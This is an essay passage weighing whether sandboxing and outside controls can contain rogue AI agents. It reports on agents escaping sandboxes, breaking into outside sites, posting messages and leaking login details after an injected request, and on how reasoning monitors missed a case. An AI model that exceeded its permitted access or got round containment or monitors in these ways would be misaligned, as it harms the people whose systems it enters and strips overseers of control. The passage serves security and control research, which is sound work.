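Matthew Green, the cryptographer who wrote about machine-checked proofs, took up the engineering question in September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and he criticizes OpenAI harshly. He writes that an internal team saw an agent posting messages in late May and did nothing, and that after the July crash the company rebuilt the server without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. On those facts, better maintenance and a quicker response might have been enough.

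But Green also collects facts that suggest the problem went beyond a single badly run sandbox. Anthropic found similar incidents, and Google's Gemini got into outside websites. Outside investigators kept finding more traces of agents on public sites. In late September, after weeks of strengthening its defences, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had again contacted an outside system. Specialists now doubt that ordinary virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, can contain the most capable models.

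One lesson OpenAI draws in its technical report is that security controls should be "independent of one another". The company says it is rebuilding its networks so that one compromised service cannot by itself open a way to the internet. Suppose two barriers each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 times. If half of each barrier's failures come from a shared component, both fail about 50 times as often. A second barrier that depends on the same component therefore adds less protection, just as a second engineer who has read the same textbook adds less evidence.

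Monitoring can have this problem too. Both companies use programs that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm. OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had improved that system using hindsight from the incident, so this is partly a test on a known attack. Anthropic tried a new monitor of the same general kind on its own incidents. The monitor missed the worst one because it relied on Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

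### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI should be understood as a normal technology, whose risks people can manage one by one. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they try to combine the two readings. They agree with the security engineers on the main point, that the break-ins were primarily security failures and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also think companies should be liable for what their agents do.

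They disagree with the security engineers about what comes next. They write that controlling agents takes more than applying "30-year-old security methods" to a new field, and that methods that work today will fail against stronger agents unless people keep investing in better ones. They call this kind of security "AI control". They want research into new methods, usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools.

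They agree with the safety researchers that the need is urgent, but they expect an extra dollar to do more good in control than in alignment. The incidents give them a decent argument, because OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. A little more effort will probably achieve a lot when it goes into a good tool that isn't being used. That advantage should shrink as companies start using the tools, and OpenAI's trouble in September suggests that the easy gains may not last long.

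Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to build defences against particular dangers, such as autonomous hacking. A safety researcher could reply that such defences can miss unforeseen dangers, since in May nobody at OpenAI had listed "agents set up a message board" as a danger. Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion suits the framework they already held, but they say where it went wrong: they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast models could improve at hacking.

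### What containment can cap

Two months before any of these disclosures, Anthropic described how it contains Claude. It wrote that training and safeguards lower the chance that an agent fails, while containment limits the damage if it does. Training and safeguards had been improving, but the potential damage was growing as companies gave agents more ability and access. Anthropic also wrote that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and that Claude models had already escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

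One of Anthropic's exercises shows why training alone is not enough. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious request into the company's coding agent. The agent copied out secret login details in 24 of 25 trials. Defences against text from strangers did not apply because the request came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack. Asking users for approval is also a weak safeguard, since they approved about 93% of the requests they saw.

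Containment had also failed in ways that nobody at Anthropic had expected. In one case reported by outsiders, an agent sent a user's files to an attacker's account at an address that the network rules correctly allowed. The widely used isolation software had worked, but a component that Anthropic had written itself had failed. In the same product, the agent's isolation was strong enough to prevent customers' own security software from monitoring it.

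### What follows for the three claims

The incidents bear on the insufficiency claim only indirectly, because that claim is about determined attackers and the incidents involved only testers who had told the models to hack something. The testers had also removed several model-level defences. OpenAI later found that its research model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The incidents do show that safety training alone can fail without an attacker, so it is not enough for a company to worry only about prompt injection.

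The break-ins are good evidence for the outside-control claim where a barrier was missing. Blocking the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and tighter limits on which sites agents could use would have prevented most of what happened at AISI. The OpenAI case is less clear, because the claim is that there should be at least one outside control, and OpenAI had one that failed. That failure does not refute the claim, but it makes "at least one" look like a low standard for an agent that is good at finding flaws. It also weakens the assumption, used in calculations of limited damage, that the limit will hold.

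The evidence counts most against the architecture-only claim. AISI ran different models under broadly the same conditions and reported that agents overstepped in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The comparison is rough, because some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and some runs had faulty instructions. Still, all 122 runs had the open connection, so it cannot explain why one model misused it so much more often than the rest.

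A defender of the architecture-only claim can answer that AISI's architecture was wrong, and that the difference between the models would not have mattered with a correct one. But at OpenAI the difference mattered even with a barrier in place, because agents that had stopped when faced with an impossible task would never have found the barrier's flaws.
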